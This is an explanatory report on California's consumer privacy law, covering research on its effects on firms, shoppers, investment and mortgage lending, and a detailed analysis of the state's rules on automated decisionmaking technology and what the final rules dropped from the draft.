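Lu and Liu (2025), in *How Valuable Are Consumers' Digital Footprints?*, argue that standard studies of share prices understate such losses. They combined share prices with the prices of options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price), which reflect investors' expectations. They estimate that the passage of privacy laws in Europe and California cost companies that rely heavily on consumer apps 10% to 20% of their share value on average. They put big technology firms' loss from the CCPA at $1.06 billion, which is hard to reconcile with those percentages, since 10% of a single company worth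 $500 billion is $50 billion.

Losses are more plausible for companies that mainly trade data. In an undergraduate thesis, Hu found that shares of digital advertising companies and data brokers fell in the days around key dates for the CCPA and the CPRA.

### What shoppers bought

Online shops use machine learning to decide which products and advertisements to show each visitor. If the CCPA left them with less data, their recommendations should have worsened and people should have bought less. Bae, Mayya and Nian (2023), in *Privacy Regulation and Its Unintended Consequence on Consumption Behaviors*, looked for this effect in card and bank records from January 2019 to December 2020. They paired 43,502 Californians with similar people in Arizona, Nevada, Oregon and Washington.

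After the law took effect, the Californians spent about $94 a month less than their counterparts, a difference the researchers put at 4.3%. They also returned about $2 (3.0%) more in goods each month, which could mean that their purchases suited them less well. But the researchers found this increase only after adjusting for how much people bought. Without that adjustment, returns rose by $0.60, which could easily be chance.

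Ten of the study's twelve months under the CCPA fell in the pandemic. Bae and colleagues adjusted for the number of COVID-19 cases and for whether a state had issued a stay-at-home order. The second adjustment achieves little because all five states issued orders within about two weeks of each other. The study also counts an order as still in force in every later month, so it does not account for how long or how strict each lockdown was. Californians also spent more time browsing the web than people in the other states, but this might mean either that they struggled to find suitable products or only that they were at home more.

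Demirci and colleagues found that spending stayed steady after the new laws of 2023, which came well after the lockdowns. This is another reason to suspect that the pandemic caused much of the fall. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because Californians had already had the main CCPA rights for three years by then.

In the shopping study, Bae and colleagues estimated which companies had annual revenue above $25 million, the CCPA's threshold at the time, and counted the advertising tools on their websites. After the law, companies above the threshold used about one fewer tool than smaller companies did, compared with an earlier average of 7.79. The change is modest, but it supports the claim that businesses reduced their use of data before many customers asked them to. The low opt-out rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the law affected them.

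### Investment after Europe's privacy law

Recent research on investment mostly concerns the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. American investors put 13% less venture capital into European companies because of the GDPR, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2025), which summarises a study by Jian Jia and colleagues of nearly 100,000 deals. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that American investors' deals in Europe fell from about 80 a month in 2014 to about 50 after the GDPR took effect, while their deals at home rose from 200 to about 350. Better opportunities in the United States may therefore explain part of the gap.

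In *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, Koski (2025) studied drug and biotechnology companies among the world's largest research spenders. Koski estimates that by the fourth year after a strict privacy law took effect, the affected companies had cut their research spending by about 39%, with larger cuts at smaller companies. This estimate probably has little bearing on the CCPA, because the CCPA exempts medical records covered by federal health privacy law.

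In *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, the Bay Area Council, a Californian business group, reports a study that found less AI innovation under the GDPR, as measured by patents, publications and companies. The group presents the study as a lesson for balancing rules and growth. Martin and von Grafenstein, however, reviewed the economic research in *Innovation and the GDPR* and concluded that there is surprisingly little of it and that some of the better-known papers have significant flaws.

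The CCPA should have a smaller effect on investment than the GDPR. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground, such as consent, before it processes personal data, while the CCPA mostly lets a business collect data until someone objects. Investors can also avoid the GDPR more easily, by funding an American company that serves only Americans. They cannot avoid the CCPA by funding a Texan company instead of a Californian one, since either will probably want Californian customers.

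### Large firms and small ones

Studies of the GDPR support the prediction that privacy law favours large firms. Research reviewed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) found that the regulation reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms bore more of the burden. Websites also moved their business to the largest suppliers of web technology, which could best afford to comply. Canayaz and colleagues cite a study which found that every supplier lost from the GDPR, but that Google lost relatively little and gained market share in advertising and analytics.

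The CCPA could favour large firms in two ways. First, the cost of compliance is partly fixed, which would lead some smaller competitors to leave the market or drop certain services, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Gupta, McGowan and Ongena (2023), in *The cost of privacy*, likewise find that the fixed costs favour larger lenders. Second, the opt-out right restricts only trade in data, so a company that owns a search engine, a video site and a shop can combine a great deal of data without buying any.

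The thresholds exempt most small businesses, which limits both effects and may give some of these businesses an advantage over larger rivals. But a small company that buys its data can still lose if the law covers its suppliers, because those suppliers have less data to sell. The companies most at risk are too small to have much data of their own but are either large enough for the law to cover them or dependent on suppliers it covers.

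Legislators could reduce this bias without weakening privacy. In the model of Canayaz and colleagues, limits on what firms collect from their own customers favour incumbents less than limits on trade in data. The purpose limits in section 7002 apply to a company's own use of data as well as to sales, so enforcing them more strictly would restrict large platforms as well as companies that buy data.

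### California's AI boom

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia all have their headquarters in California, and the state's AI industry has grown enormously since the CCPA took effect. This growth does not show that the law was harmless, because California could keep its lead over other states even if the law slowed AI development across the country. The law applies based on where a company's customers live rather than where the company is based, so it gives developers little reason to leave.

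The companies behind the boom are also mostly different from the small data buyers that the CCPA seems most likely to hurt. Developers of large language models train mainly on public text that the law exempts and on conversations with their own users. Klausing and Cheng's finding is also compatible with the boom, since innovation could flourish in Silicon Valley while declining in places with a smaller technology sector.

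We also can't tell from fast growth how fast the industry would have grown without the law. If AI investment in California grew ninefold but would otherwise have grown tenfold, the law would have reduced it by 10%, and the boom would look much the same. The boom does show that nearly seven years of the CCPA have not ended the state's dominance in technology, the outcome Governor Newsom feared from the newer rules.

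## What happened to mortgage prices and access after the law

Researchers can study data-driven decisions more closely with mortgage records than with data on profits or patents. Under the federal Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most lenders report each application they receive, with the applicant's race and income, the decision and, since 2018, the interest rate. Many lenders assess applicants with software, so these records could show whether the CCPA made loans more expensive and whether it changed how lenders treat different groups.

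Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy many American mortgages from lenders. About a week after the CCPA passed, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), urged California's legislators to consider the law's effect on this market, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA Anxious About Impact of New California Privacy Bill on Mortgages* (2018).

Two teams of economists compared loans from 2018 to 2021 on either side of California's borders with Arizona, Nevada and Oregon. One found that online lenders' rates fell relative to other lenders', while the other found that Californian rates rose relative to those in neighbouring states.

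### Fintechs compared with other lenders

In *Privacy regulation and fintech lending* (2023), Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues count a lender as a fintech if it can preapprove a mortgage online. They cite a survey in which 70% of American households had high trust in traditional financial institutions to look after their data, but only 30% had high trust in fintechs. If people are more willing to share data when they have control over it, fintechs should therefore gain the most. With more data, they could identify borrowers who are less likely to default and charge them less.

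The method is a difference-in-differences comparison with a third difference added. Suppose that after January 2020 fintechs' rates fall by 0.50 percentage points in California and 0.45 in Nevada, while other lenders' rates fall by 0.46 and 0.45. Fintechs' rates have then fallen 0.04 points more than their rivals' in California but no more than their rivals' in Nevada, so the estimated effect is −0.04 points, or −4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Anything that changed rates equally at all Californian lenders, or helped fintechs equally in every state, cancels out.

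The estimated fall in rates has halved since the 2023 drafts. *Management Science* has accepted a revised version, whose main comparison leaves out banks and sets fintechs against other lenders that take no deposits. Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *Online Appendix to Privacy regulation and fintech lending*, put the banks back in, which makes the results comparable with the drafts:

| Change at fintechs relative to other lenders | 2023 drafts | Published version, with banks |
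|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | −8 basis points | −4.1 basis points |
| Applications | about +14% | +13% |
| Applications denied | +1 point | +0.7 points |
| Loans made | increase | +10% |
| Loans 30 days late after a year | not given | −0.3 points (could be chance) |

On a typical loan of $315,000, a rate 4.1 basis points lower saves about $7 a month.

The other changes are consistent with fintechs learning more about their applicants. Rates varied more between borrowers of the same lender in the same neighbourhood, as they would if the lender could tell those borrowers apart. On loans they kept rather than sold, fintechs also increased their use of non-standard credit-scoring models by about 5 to 6 percentage points.

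The evidence on defaults matters most, because better screening should mean fewer bad loans. The abstract of the published article, *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending*, reports that default rates fell more for fintechs than for other lenders. But when the comparison includes banks, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

Fintechs' rates could also have fallen because their applicants were more creditworthy. Doerr and colleagues found no change in fintech applicants' incomes or in the size of their loans relative to income and property value. That rules out the most obvious shifts in who applied, but the public mortgage data omit credit scores. If people with high scores moved to fintechs in 2020, fintechs' average rates would have fallen even without better screening.

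The records also don't show what data anyone shared. They list the scoring model a lender used, which is at best an indirect sign that the lender had more information. Interest rates are available only from 2018, so the researchers had just one year-to-year change, from 2018 to 2019, to check whether fintechs and their rivals had been following the same trend.

### California compared with its neighbours

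Gupta and colleagues asked whether the cost of complying with the CCPA made mortgages more expensive. They first compared banks headquartered in California with banks elsewhere. After the law was announced in 2018, spending on legal services, data processing and telecommunications at the Californian banks rose by $471 per million dollars of assets relative to the others. That is $880,000 for the average bank, with assets of about $1.9 billion. This spending did not rise further when the law took effect in 2020.

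The November 2023 draft gives the $880,000 as a quarterly cost in its introduction and an annual cost in its conclusion. Gupta and colleagues point out that borrowers paid an extra $480 a year per million dollars of mortgages, nearly the same as the $471 increase in banks' costs. But if the $471 is quarterly, banks' costs rose by almost $1,900 a year per million, about four times the increase for borrowers.

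To measure the effect on prices, Gupta and colleagues used about a million loans in border counties, all from lenders that operated on both sides of the border. After the law took effect, rates in California rose by 4.6 to 4.8 basis points relative to the neighbouring counties. On a $315,200 loan with ordinary monthly repayments, an increase of 4.6 basis points costs about $8 a month, or $2,900 over 30 years, and the total is lower for anyone who sells or refinances early. Gupta and colleagues' estimate of $4,350 is too high because they applied the increase to the full $315,200 every year, as if the borrower repaid nothing until the end.

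They also report that bank credit in California fell by 3.4% compared with nonbanks, which lend without taking deposits, but their tables show a fall of about 15% on that comparison. The 3.4% is roughly the net fall in bank lending relative to the neighbouring counties, after allowing for a general rise in Californian lending, and it is small enough that it could be chance.

In neighbourhoods with below-median incomes, banks cut lending by about 24% relative to nonbanks, compared with 13% in richer ones. Banks' rates rose 3 basis points more than nonbanks' in the poorer neighbourhoods and about as much as nonbanks' in the richer ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to compliance costs that do not depend on the size of the loan. If complying costs a lender $60 a year per borrower, it has to add 4 basis points to the rate on a $150,000 loan but only 1 basis point on a $600,000 loan.

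The compliance-cost explanation has two weaknesses. First, nonbanks sell most of their loans, so Gupta and colleagues expect them to pass most of the costs to the loans' buyers, yet nonbanks' rates rose about as much as banks' did. Second, competition can explain why banks didn't charge more than nonbanks, but it is less clear why nonbanks charged more than before, unless they took advantage of their rivals' higher costs. Gupta and colleagues had reported a simpler result in a March 2023 draft, in which banks' loan spreads rose by 8 basis points and nonbanks did not charge more.

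The second weakness is that lending rose along with prices. The total value of mortgages in the Californian border counties grew by about 10% relative to the neighbouring ones. Higher costs should have reduced lending, whereas stronger demand raises both lending and rates. Gupta and colleagues think Californians responded more strongly to the low interest rates of 2020 and 2021. If so, lenders may have charged more in California because they had more applications than they could handle, rather than because of the privacy law.

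Adjusting for COVID-19 cases and deaths did not change the results, but that adjustment doesn't capture differences in housing demand. *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending* cites a 2025 version of the paper under the title *The cost of data privacy law*.

### How both results can be right

Neither result rules out the other, because the fintech study cannot detect a rise in rates that affects all Californian lenders equally. Suppose fintechs made 16% of the loans, roughly their market share before the law according to figures in the June 2023 draft by Doerr and colleagues. If Californian rates rose by 1.4 basis points at fintechs and 5.5 at other lenders, the average rise would be 4.8 basis points, and fintech rates would have fallen by 4.1 basis points relative to those of other lenders. Both results would then be correct, and a Californian who borrowed from a fintech would still have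 paid slightly more than without the law.

This calculation combines estimates from different samples, so it shows only that the results are compatible. The results would be harder to reconcile if most nonbanks were fintechs, because Gupta and colleagues found that nonbanks' rates rose by about 5 basis points.

Doerr and colleagues accept that compliance costs probably increased, but reply in their August 2023 draft that costs alone can't explain why fintechs received more applications, varied their rates more and used more non-traditional data. This is a fair point about applications, because a new compliance cost gives people no reason to apply to a fintech.

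But strong demand could explain parts of both results. Fintechs process applications faster, so they would have had less need to raise rates when demand rose. If demand grew more in California than in neighbouring states, average Californian rates would rise and fintechs would become relatively cheaper there, as the two teams found. Doerr and colleagues controlled for differences between neighbourhoods in each year and for nationwide changes at each kind of lender. Neither control removes an advantage that fintechs have only where demand is unusually high. But the law's effect on fintechs' rates appears in loans for buying homes as well as in refinancing, so a refinancing boom cannot be the whole explanation.

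### The exemption for financial data

A more basic problem is that most of the data in a mortgage application is exempt from the CCPA's consumer rights, as it was when Ana applied for her loan. Both teams respond that the law covers most lenders, which is true but does not address the loan data. Doerr and colleagues state in their appendix that "virtually all banks and fintech lenders fall under the CCPA", without mentioning the exemption. Gupta and colleagues note that most mortgage lenders exceed the law's thresholds, and they acknowledge in a footnote that credit-reporting data is exempt.

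The trust explanation can still hold despite the exemption if borrowers don't know about it. Doerr and colleagues show that Google searches for the CCPA rose steeply in California in late 2019, and they reproduce privacy notices from two mortgage lenders' websites that describe the new rights. Borrowers who read such a notice just before applying may well assume that those rights cover their application. They would then share more because of a protection they don't have, like the students who revealed more when they could tick a box.

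The law does cover some useful data. If an applicant's phone company or landlord is large enough for the CCPA to cover, she has rights over its records of her payments. Lenders often need her consent to use these records in scoring, and she may consent more readily if she can stop the records from being sold. Access to them would help most when a lender has little other information about her. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac restrict the data their automated systems accept from lenders, so the records matter less for loans those two companies buy.

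For Gupta and colleagues, the exemption removes much of the expected cost, because lenders don't have to find and delete loan files. Lenders still have to handle requests about website visitors and marketing lists, and they can still be sued over data breaches, for which the law sets damages of $100 to $750 per consumer. A breach affecting 100,000 borrowers could cost between $10 million and $75 million. The liability per borrower doesn't depend on loan size, so it could also explain why poorer areas did worse.

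Lenders may have thought the CCPA required little of them. Chrisman Commentary (2026), a mortgage-industry newsletter, says lenders assumed that complying with federal privacy law was enough, and warns that this assumption has become less reliable as state laws change. A lender that made this assumption in 2020 had little reason to spend heavily on CCPA compliance.

Two other details in the paper by Gupta and colleagues do not match the law well. In a footnote, they describe the CCPA as banning companies from combining data from two or more sources to make business decisions, but the law contains no such general ban. The largest price increases were at credit unions, whose rates rose about 9 basis points more than those of state-chartered banks. Credit unions are member-owned and not run for profit, so it is debatable whether the CCPA covers them.

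Comparing states could help show how much the exemption matters. Utah exempts financial institutions themselves as well as their data, according to MBA's *State Data Protection Issues*, a list kept by the mortgage lenders' trade association. If the CCPA is expensive because it covers the parts of a lender's business outside the federal exemption, lenders' costs should have risen after California's law but not after Utah's. If lenders' costs or fintechs' rates changed in Utah too, something other than legal duties, such as borrowers' beliefs, would have to explain the change.

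Exempting this data also limits what a privacy law can do about biased lending. Byrd (2026) argues that Maryland's privacy law leaves a critical gap in the regulation of AI lending because it exempts credit-reporting data.

Removing the exemption could also do harm, judging by an Indian privacy rule that took data away from fintech lenders. Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that people whom lenders turned down because of the rule were 13.7 percentage points less likely to have any formal credit four years later. They had missed out on a first digital loan, which had been a way into ordinary credit. Agarwal and colleagues still estimate that consumers as a whole gained 0.53%, while lenders' profits fell by 15%. The CCPA left lenders with their data, so we can't learn from the Californian studies whether a stricter American law would have similar effects.

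### Racial gaps in what borrowers pay

A difference between the average rates of Black and white borrowers does not prove discrimination, because their credit scores and down payments may also differ. *Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Fintech Era*, a 2019 working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, addresses this problem by using loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. When either company buys a loan, it takes over the risk of default and charges the lender a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The lender therefore pays the same fee for two borrowers who match on both measures, so credit risk cannot explain a difference in their rates.

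By this method, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on home purchase loans and 3.6 basis points more on refinancing, which cost them $765 million a year in total. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that lenders charged more where they had little competition or expected borrowers not to shop around.

In the 2019 draft, the gap was 40% smaller at fintechs. But in the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022, the estimated total cost was about $450 million, and the gaps on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were similar at fintechs and other lenders. Moving borrowers to fintechs would therefore not necessarily reduce the price gap.

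In more recent data, the answer differs for price and access. *Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending* examined loans from 2018 to 2023. Large banks charged minority borrowers about the same as white borrowers, or slightly less, but denied minority applicants much more often, according to a summary by Gies College of Business (2025). Fintechs charged higher rates and fees overall but had narrower racial gaps in denials. Credit unions had the lowest rates and the largest racial gaps in price. These gaps do not directly measure discrimination. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), which used fuller data on creditworthiness, treats the remaining gaps as an upper limit on discrimination.

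The fintech study comes closest to testing whether the CCPA changed any of this. When the comparison includes banks, fintechs' rates fell relative to other lenders' by 5.7 basis points for Black and Hispanic borrowers and 3.3 for everyone else. The difference of 2.4 basis points would be nearly a third of the 7.9-basis-point gap, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. It also applies only to borrowers who use fintechs. If fintechs make 16% of loans, it would narrow the market-wide gap by about 0.4 basis points.

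The appendix also reports denial rates by group, under a heading that describes them as lower among underserved borrowers. The estimated increase in denial rates was 0.8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants and 1.1 for others. The first estimate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.6 points, so the data cannot show that the two groups fared differently.

Greater variation in rates could help or hurt the same borrowers. If a fintech can see that a Black applicant with a thin credit file has always paid her rent, it has less reason to judge her by a group average. But the same data might show that she rarely compares offers, and the fintech could then charge her more. A clear fall in defaults would favour the explanation that lenders are judging individual risk better, but the study shows no clear fall once banks are included in the comparison.

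Gupta and colleagues looked at income rather than race. In their main tables, they adjust for whether a borrower is white but don't test whether the gap between white and other borrowers changed after the law. Their results could still matter for racial gaps, since the borrowers who lost access to bank loans may have gone to fintechs instead. Given the patterns since 2018, such a move would tend to help minority applicants get loans but could leave them with higher rates. Denials alone would miss part of the change, because people also leave applications incomplete, withdraw them or reject approved loans. Meehan and Park (2025) studied these outcomes along with denials in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*.

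*Data Privacy, Automation Help Minority Borrowers* (Hollier, 2025) reports that the gap in mortgage denials between minority and other borrowers was 3% smaller in states with privacy laws. If that means 3% of the gap, a gap of 10 percentage points would shrink to 9.7. This appears to be the only direct comparison of privacy laws with racial gaps in lending, and it concerns only denials. The figure covers several states with different laws, and states that pass privacy laws may differ in other ways that affect lending.

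Nobody appears to have measured the CCPA's effect on the racial gap in mortgage rates across all lenders. Researchers could use public records to compare how the gap changed in California and in neighbouring states, but the border counties may contain too few loans. If their estimates were as precise as those in the fintech study, they could reliably detect only a change of about 3 basis points or more, which is over a third of the gap Bartlett and colleagues first estimated.

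## What the automated-decision rules cover and leave out

Most of the CCPA regulates data, so it affects decisions only by changing what information the decision-maker has. The Agency's rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) regulate the decision itself. From 1 January 2027, a business that lets software make certain important decisions about people must tell them beforehand, explain the result to anyone who asks, and sometimes let them opt out.

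The California Privacy Protection Agency began collecting comments on these rules in February 2023, according to its official record of the process, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. The Agency published a draft in November 2024, narrowed it in May 2025 and adopted it that July.

### When a person is involved enough

The rules apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking, which means that a business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, set out what a human reviewer has to do for a decision to fall outside the rules. The reviewer must:

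- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Suppose software gives each applicant for a flat a score out of 100. A letting agent who doesn't know whether 62 is a good score fails the first test. One who understands the score but reads nothing else in the file fails the second, and one who reads the whole file but must follow the score fails the third. In each case the software counts as ADMT, even though a person signs the rejection letter.

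A business that passes all three tests can use the same software without any of the ADMT duties, as the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out. The second test is the hardest to enforce, because the rules set no minimum time for a review. A recruiter who reviews 1,000 applications in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Francis and Gluck think the rules are fairly demanding, but expect questions about companies that rely on automated scores with little oversight.

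### Which decisions count

The duties apply to a "significant decision", one that results in the provision or denial of:

- financial services, such as loans, bank accounts and instalment plans;
- housing, unless the decision depends only on whether the home is vacant and the payment goes through;
- education, meaning admission, qualifications, suspension and expulsion;
- work, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal, and the allocation of tasks to employees;
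- healthcare.

The rules cover less than this list suggests because the CCPA's older exemptions still apply. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed references to them from the definition only because it thought the statute was clear enough. Loans are on the list, but most of the data in a loan application is exempt, so the lender that turned Ana down probably has no ADMT duties towards her. Hospitals' medical records are exempt too, and most colleges are public or non-profit bodies, which the law generally doesn't cover. Employers have no such exemption for application forms and staff records, so the rules should matter most at work.

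### Notice, opt-out and explanation

A business must give notice when or before it collects the data that the software will use or, if it already holds the data, before the software uses it. The notice must state the specific purpose, the categories of personal information that affect the output, and how the business uses the output. It must also describe the alternative process for people who opt out, if the business has to offer one. The notice can leave out trade secrets and details that would help fraudsters.

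Opting out must be easy. A business cannot make people open an account or verify their identity first, and a cookie banner doesn't count as an opt-out method. If the software is already processing someone's data, the business has 15 business days to stop and to tell its contractors to stop. It must then wait a year before asking that person to reconsider.

But a business does not have to offer an opt-out if:

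- it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output and can overturn the decision;
- it uses the software solely to assess how well someone would perform in a job or course, in order to decide on hiring or admission;
- it uses the software solely to allocate work or set pay.

The second and third exceptions apply only if the software works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

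Anyone subject to an automated decision can also ask for an explanation. The business must describe its purpose in using the software, the logic that turned the person's data into an output, the outcome, and how it plans to use the output in future decisions about them. If it has used the software on someone more than four times in a year, it can give averages instead of explaining each decision.

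### The same software used in two ways

Suppose Ana and 999 other people apply for a sales job at the furniture chain. The chain has trained software on the records of former staff to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well each applicant would do the job.

In the first version, the software rejects everyone who scores below 60, and nobody reads their applications. Ana scores 54. The ADMT rules apply, so the chain must include a notice with the application form. It must explain her rejection only if she asks, because the Agency deleted a draft requirement to notify people of adverse decisions. If she does ask, the chain must explain how the software used her data to reach her score and tell her that a score below 60 meant rejection.

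Ana probably cannot opt out, because the software only predicts how well people would do the job. The chain would have a weaker claim to this exception from the opt-out requirement if the software predicted who would stay for a year, since staying is not the same as performing well. Even then, the chain could avoid offering an opt-out by letting rejected applicants appeal.

In the second version, the software only ranks the applicants. A recruiter who understands the scores reads every application and can choose anyone. The software no longer counts as ADMT, although it is just as biased and may still influence her.

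| Duty to Ana or the Agency | Software rejects her | Recruiter decides |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Yes | No |
| Opt-out | Only if no exception applies | No |
| Explanation on request | Yes | No |
| Risk assessment | Yes | Only if another trigger applies |

Ana keeps her ordinary CCPA rights in both versions. Inferences count as personal information, so she can probably obtain her score with a request to know, but the recruiter does not have to explain how she used it.

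Many employers will fall between these two versions. If the recruiter reads only the 50 highest-ranked applications, nobody considers any other information about the remaining 950 people. The second test requires someone to review the information relevant to the decision, so on the most natural reading, the software rejected those 950 people on its own, although the chain could argue that a human chose the cut-off.

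### Risk assessments and training

A business must assess the risks before it starts any of six activities, including selling or sharing personal information, processing most sensitive information, and using ADMT for a significant decision. Two of the others involve software that infers traits such as reliability or health, either from systematic observation of applicants, students or workers, or from someone's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or a place of worship. The furniture chain might therefore need a risk assessment if its software judged applicants from recorded video interviews, even if a recruiter made every decision.

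Sixth, a business needs an assessment if it intends to use personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train technology that recognises faces or emotions, verifies identity, or profiles people by their bodies. Francis and Gluck call this requirement new among general state privacy laws. The requirement also covers a developer that never makes such decisions itself but plans to let others use or buy the system for them. A business that trains ADMT on personal information and supplies it to others must give those customers the facts they need for their own assessments. The November 2024 draft also covered training for generative models and deepfakes, but the Agency dropped both. Training an ordinary chatbot on users' conversations therefore does not by itself require an assessment under this heading.

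The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the use of personal information if the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits. The rules suggest that businesses consider unlawful discrimination, among other harms. But each business weighs the risks and benefits itself, and after the 2025 changes it no longer has to document the benefits or the harms in its report. An enforcer who demands the report may therefore see which data and safeguards the business chose but not which harms it considered.

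The Agency automatically receives only summary information, such as the number of assessments and the types of data involved. An executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is accurate. The draft rules would have required businesses to submit an abridged version of each assessment.

The main deadlines are:

- **1 January 2026:** the rules took effect, and a business starting a listed activity since then has needed a risk assessment first.
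- **1 January 2027:** businesses already using ADMT for significant decisions must comply with the notice, opt-out and explanation rules. Later users must comply before they start.
- **31 December 2027:** businesses must finish risk assessments for listed activities that began before 2026 and are still going on.
- **1 April 2028:** businesses must submit information on the assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027. Later submissions are due each April.

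If an activity changes materially, the business has up to 45 days to update its assessment. If the Agency or the Attorney General requests a report, the business has 30 days to submit it. The cybersecurity audit requirements in the same package phase in separately, by April 2030.

No late amendment or lawsuit appears to have moved the January 2027 start of the ADMT duties. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date. *November 5* (CPPA, 2026) lists the items for the Agency's board meeting that month, which include rulemaking on notices and on making privacy rights easier to use, but none mentions ADMT. The formal rulemaking that the Agency opened on 4 December concerns opt-out signals.

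### What the Agency removed

The November 2024 draft would have done more about discrimination, both by covering more decisions and by requiring some businesses to test their systems.

| | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Replaces a human decision or substantially facilitates one | Replaces or substantially replaces a human decision |
| Decisions covered | Also insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services | The five categories above |
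| Effect of the decision | Access to a service, or its provision or denial | Provision or denial only |
| Behavioural advertising | Covered | Removed, with all advertising excluded from significant decisions |
| Physical and biological profiling | Separate duties to evaluate the technology and adopt safeguards | Separate duties deleted |
| Hiring exception to the opt-out | Business must have tested for discrimination and adopted policies and training against it | Software must not unlawfully discriminate |

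The Agency's board worked out much of the narrowing at a meeting on 4 April 2025, according to *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The draft had used the term "artificial intelligence". State legislators argued that the Agency had no authority to regulate AI in general, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Agency denied exceeding its powers but deleted the term, reasoning that the CCPA protects personal information whether or not an AI system processes it.

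The California Privacy Protection Agency said it made most of the cuts to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It described decisions without human involvement as a higher-risk use that deserved attention first, and said it might revisit the definitions later. It also wanted to bring the rules closer to those of other jurisdictions.

That last reason explains some changes better than others. Europe's GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which resembles the test in California's final rules. But according to Francis and Gluck, other states' privacy laws often do cover insurance, criminal justice and essential goods. Removing those categories made California's rules less like other states' laws, so the wish to reduce businesses' work better explains that removal.

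The privacy group EPIC objected to nearly all of this while the revised text was open for comment. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) objected chiefly that the new definition excludes software that heavily influences a person's decision without replacing the person. The draft would have covered a landlord who relies mainly on a tenant's score. Under the final rules, that landlord can avoid the ADMT duties by genuinely reviewing the rest of the file. EPIC also expected businesses to claim human involvement where the reviewer merely approves the software's recommendations.

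EPIC also argues that the rules don't treat it as a significant decision when a landlord's software sets a tenant's rent higher than she can afford, although they do when the software rejects her. The same gap could matter wherever discrimination takes the form of worse terms, except in pay, which the rules expressly cover.

EPIC also points out that advertisers use race, sex, income and postcodes to decide who sees offers of jobs, housing and education. If an employer shows a job ad mainly to men, women may never apply, and then no one makes a decision about them that the ADMT rules cover. Even if people opt out of data sharing, a platform can still target them using data it collected itself.

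Removing criminal justice probably matters less than EPIC suggests, because the CCPA does not cover government bodies such as police forces and courts. Removing insurance may also have a limited effect, because the same package of rules confirms that the CCPA does not cover data governed by California's Insurance Code.

The deleted section on physical and biological profiling is a bigger loss. It would have applied to systems like the facial recognition that Rite Aid used to spot shoplifters. A shop with such a system still needs a risk assessment, because biometric data that identifies people counts as sensitive. But the shop no longer has a specific duty to evaluate the technology, and turning someone away is not on the list of significant decisions.

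The change to the hiring exception is harder to judge. The final version is stricter in one respect, because an employer whose software unlawfully discriminates cannot use the exception, however carefully it tested the software. The Agency called this a flexible standard. But an employer that never tests its software has no reason to think it has lost the exception, and an applicant has little chance of finding out. The risk assessment rules don't solve this problem, because they make safeguards such as testing optional.

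### Rules that address discrimination itself

California's Civil Rights Council has written separate rules on software in employment, which have been in force since October 2025. The rules apply the state law that forbids employers to discriminate, the Fair Employment and Housing Act, to "automated-decision systems."

The Council's rules cover software that influences or supports a decision, even if a person makes the final call. Francis and Gluck think this may make them significantly broader in practice than the ADMT rules. The Council's rules apply to both versions of the furniture chain's software. If the ranking leads the recruiter to reject a disproportionate number of older applicants without a lawful justification, the chain cannot defend itself just by saying that she made the choice. An employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, is also relevant evidence in a discrimination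 claim under these rules, which gives the chain a reason to run the tests that the Agency no longer requires.

The ADMT rules cover fewer hiring decisions than civil rights law does. An applicant needs information to bring a discrimination claim, and the ADMT rules provide some of it, but only if the software decided alone. If a recruiter used the software as an aid, civil rights law still protects the applicant, but she may never learn that software ranked her.

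The legislature has since gone further on some decisions about existing staff. Under the ADMT rules, an employer can dismiss people using software alone if it gives notice and offers an appeal, but the No Robo Bosses Act forbids this. WilmerHale reports that CalChamber led the opposition to the act, calling its definitions overly broad. Two other bills from the same session, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state framework for independent audits of AI. WilmerHale expects outside audits to become more important for businesses that rely on AI, so these audits might eventually provide some of the testing that the Agency dropped.

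### How a biased model can survive notice and appeal

The ADMT rules give rights to individuals, but bias in a model is a pattern across many people. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for jobs, and 800 in each group are suitable. The software rejects the 200 unsuitable people in each group, but also rejects 100 suitable people in group B because it penalises the neighbourhoods where many of them live.

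A notice does not change any of these decisions. Applicants learn from it that the software uses their address and work history, but not that it makes more mistakes about one group than about others. A rejected applicant who receives an explanation can see how the software evaluated her, but she cannot compare that with how it evaluated anyone else.

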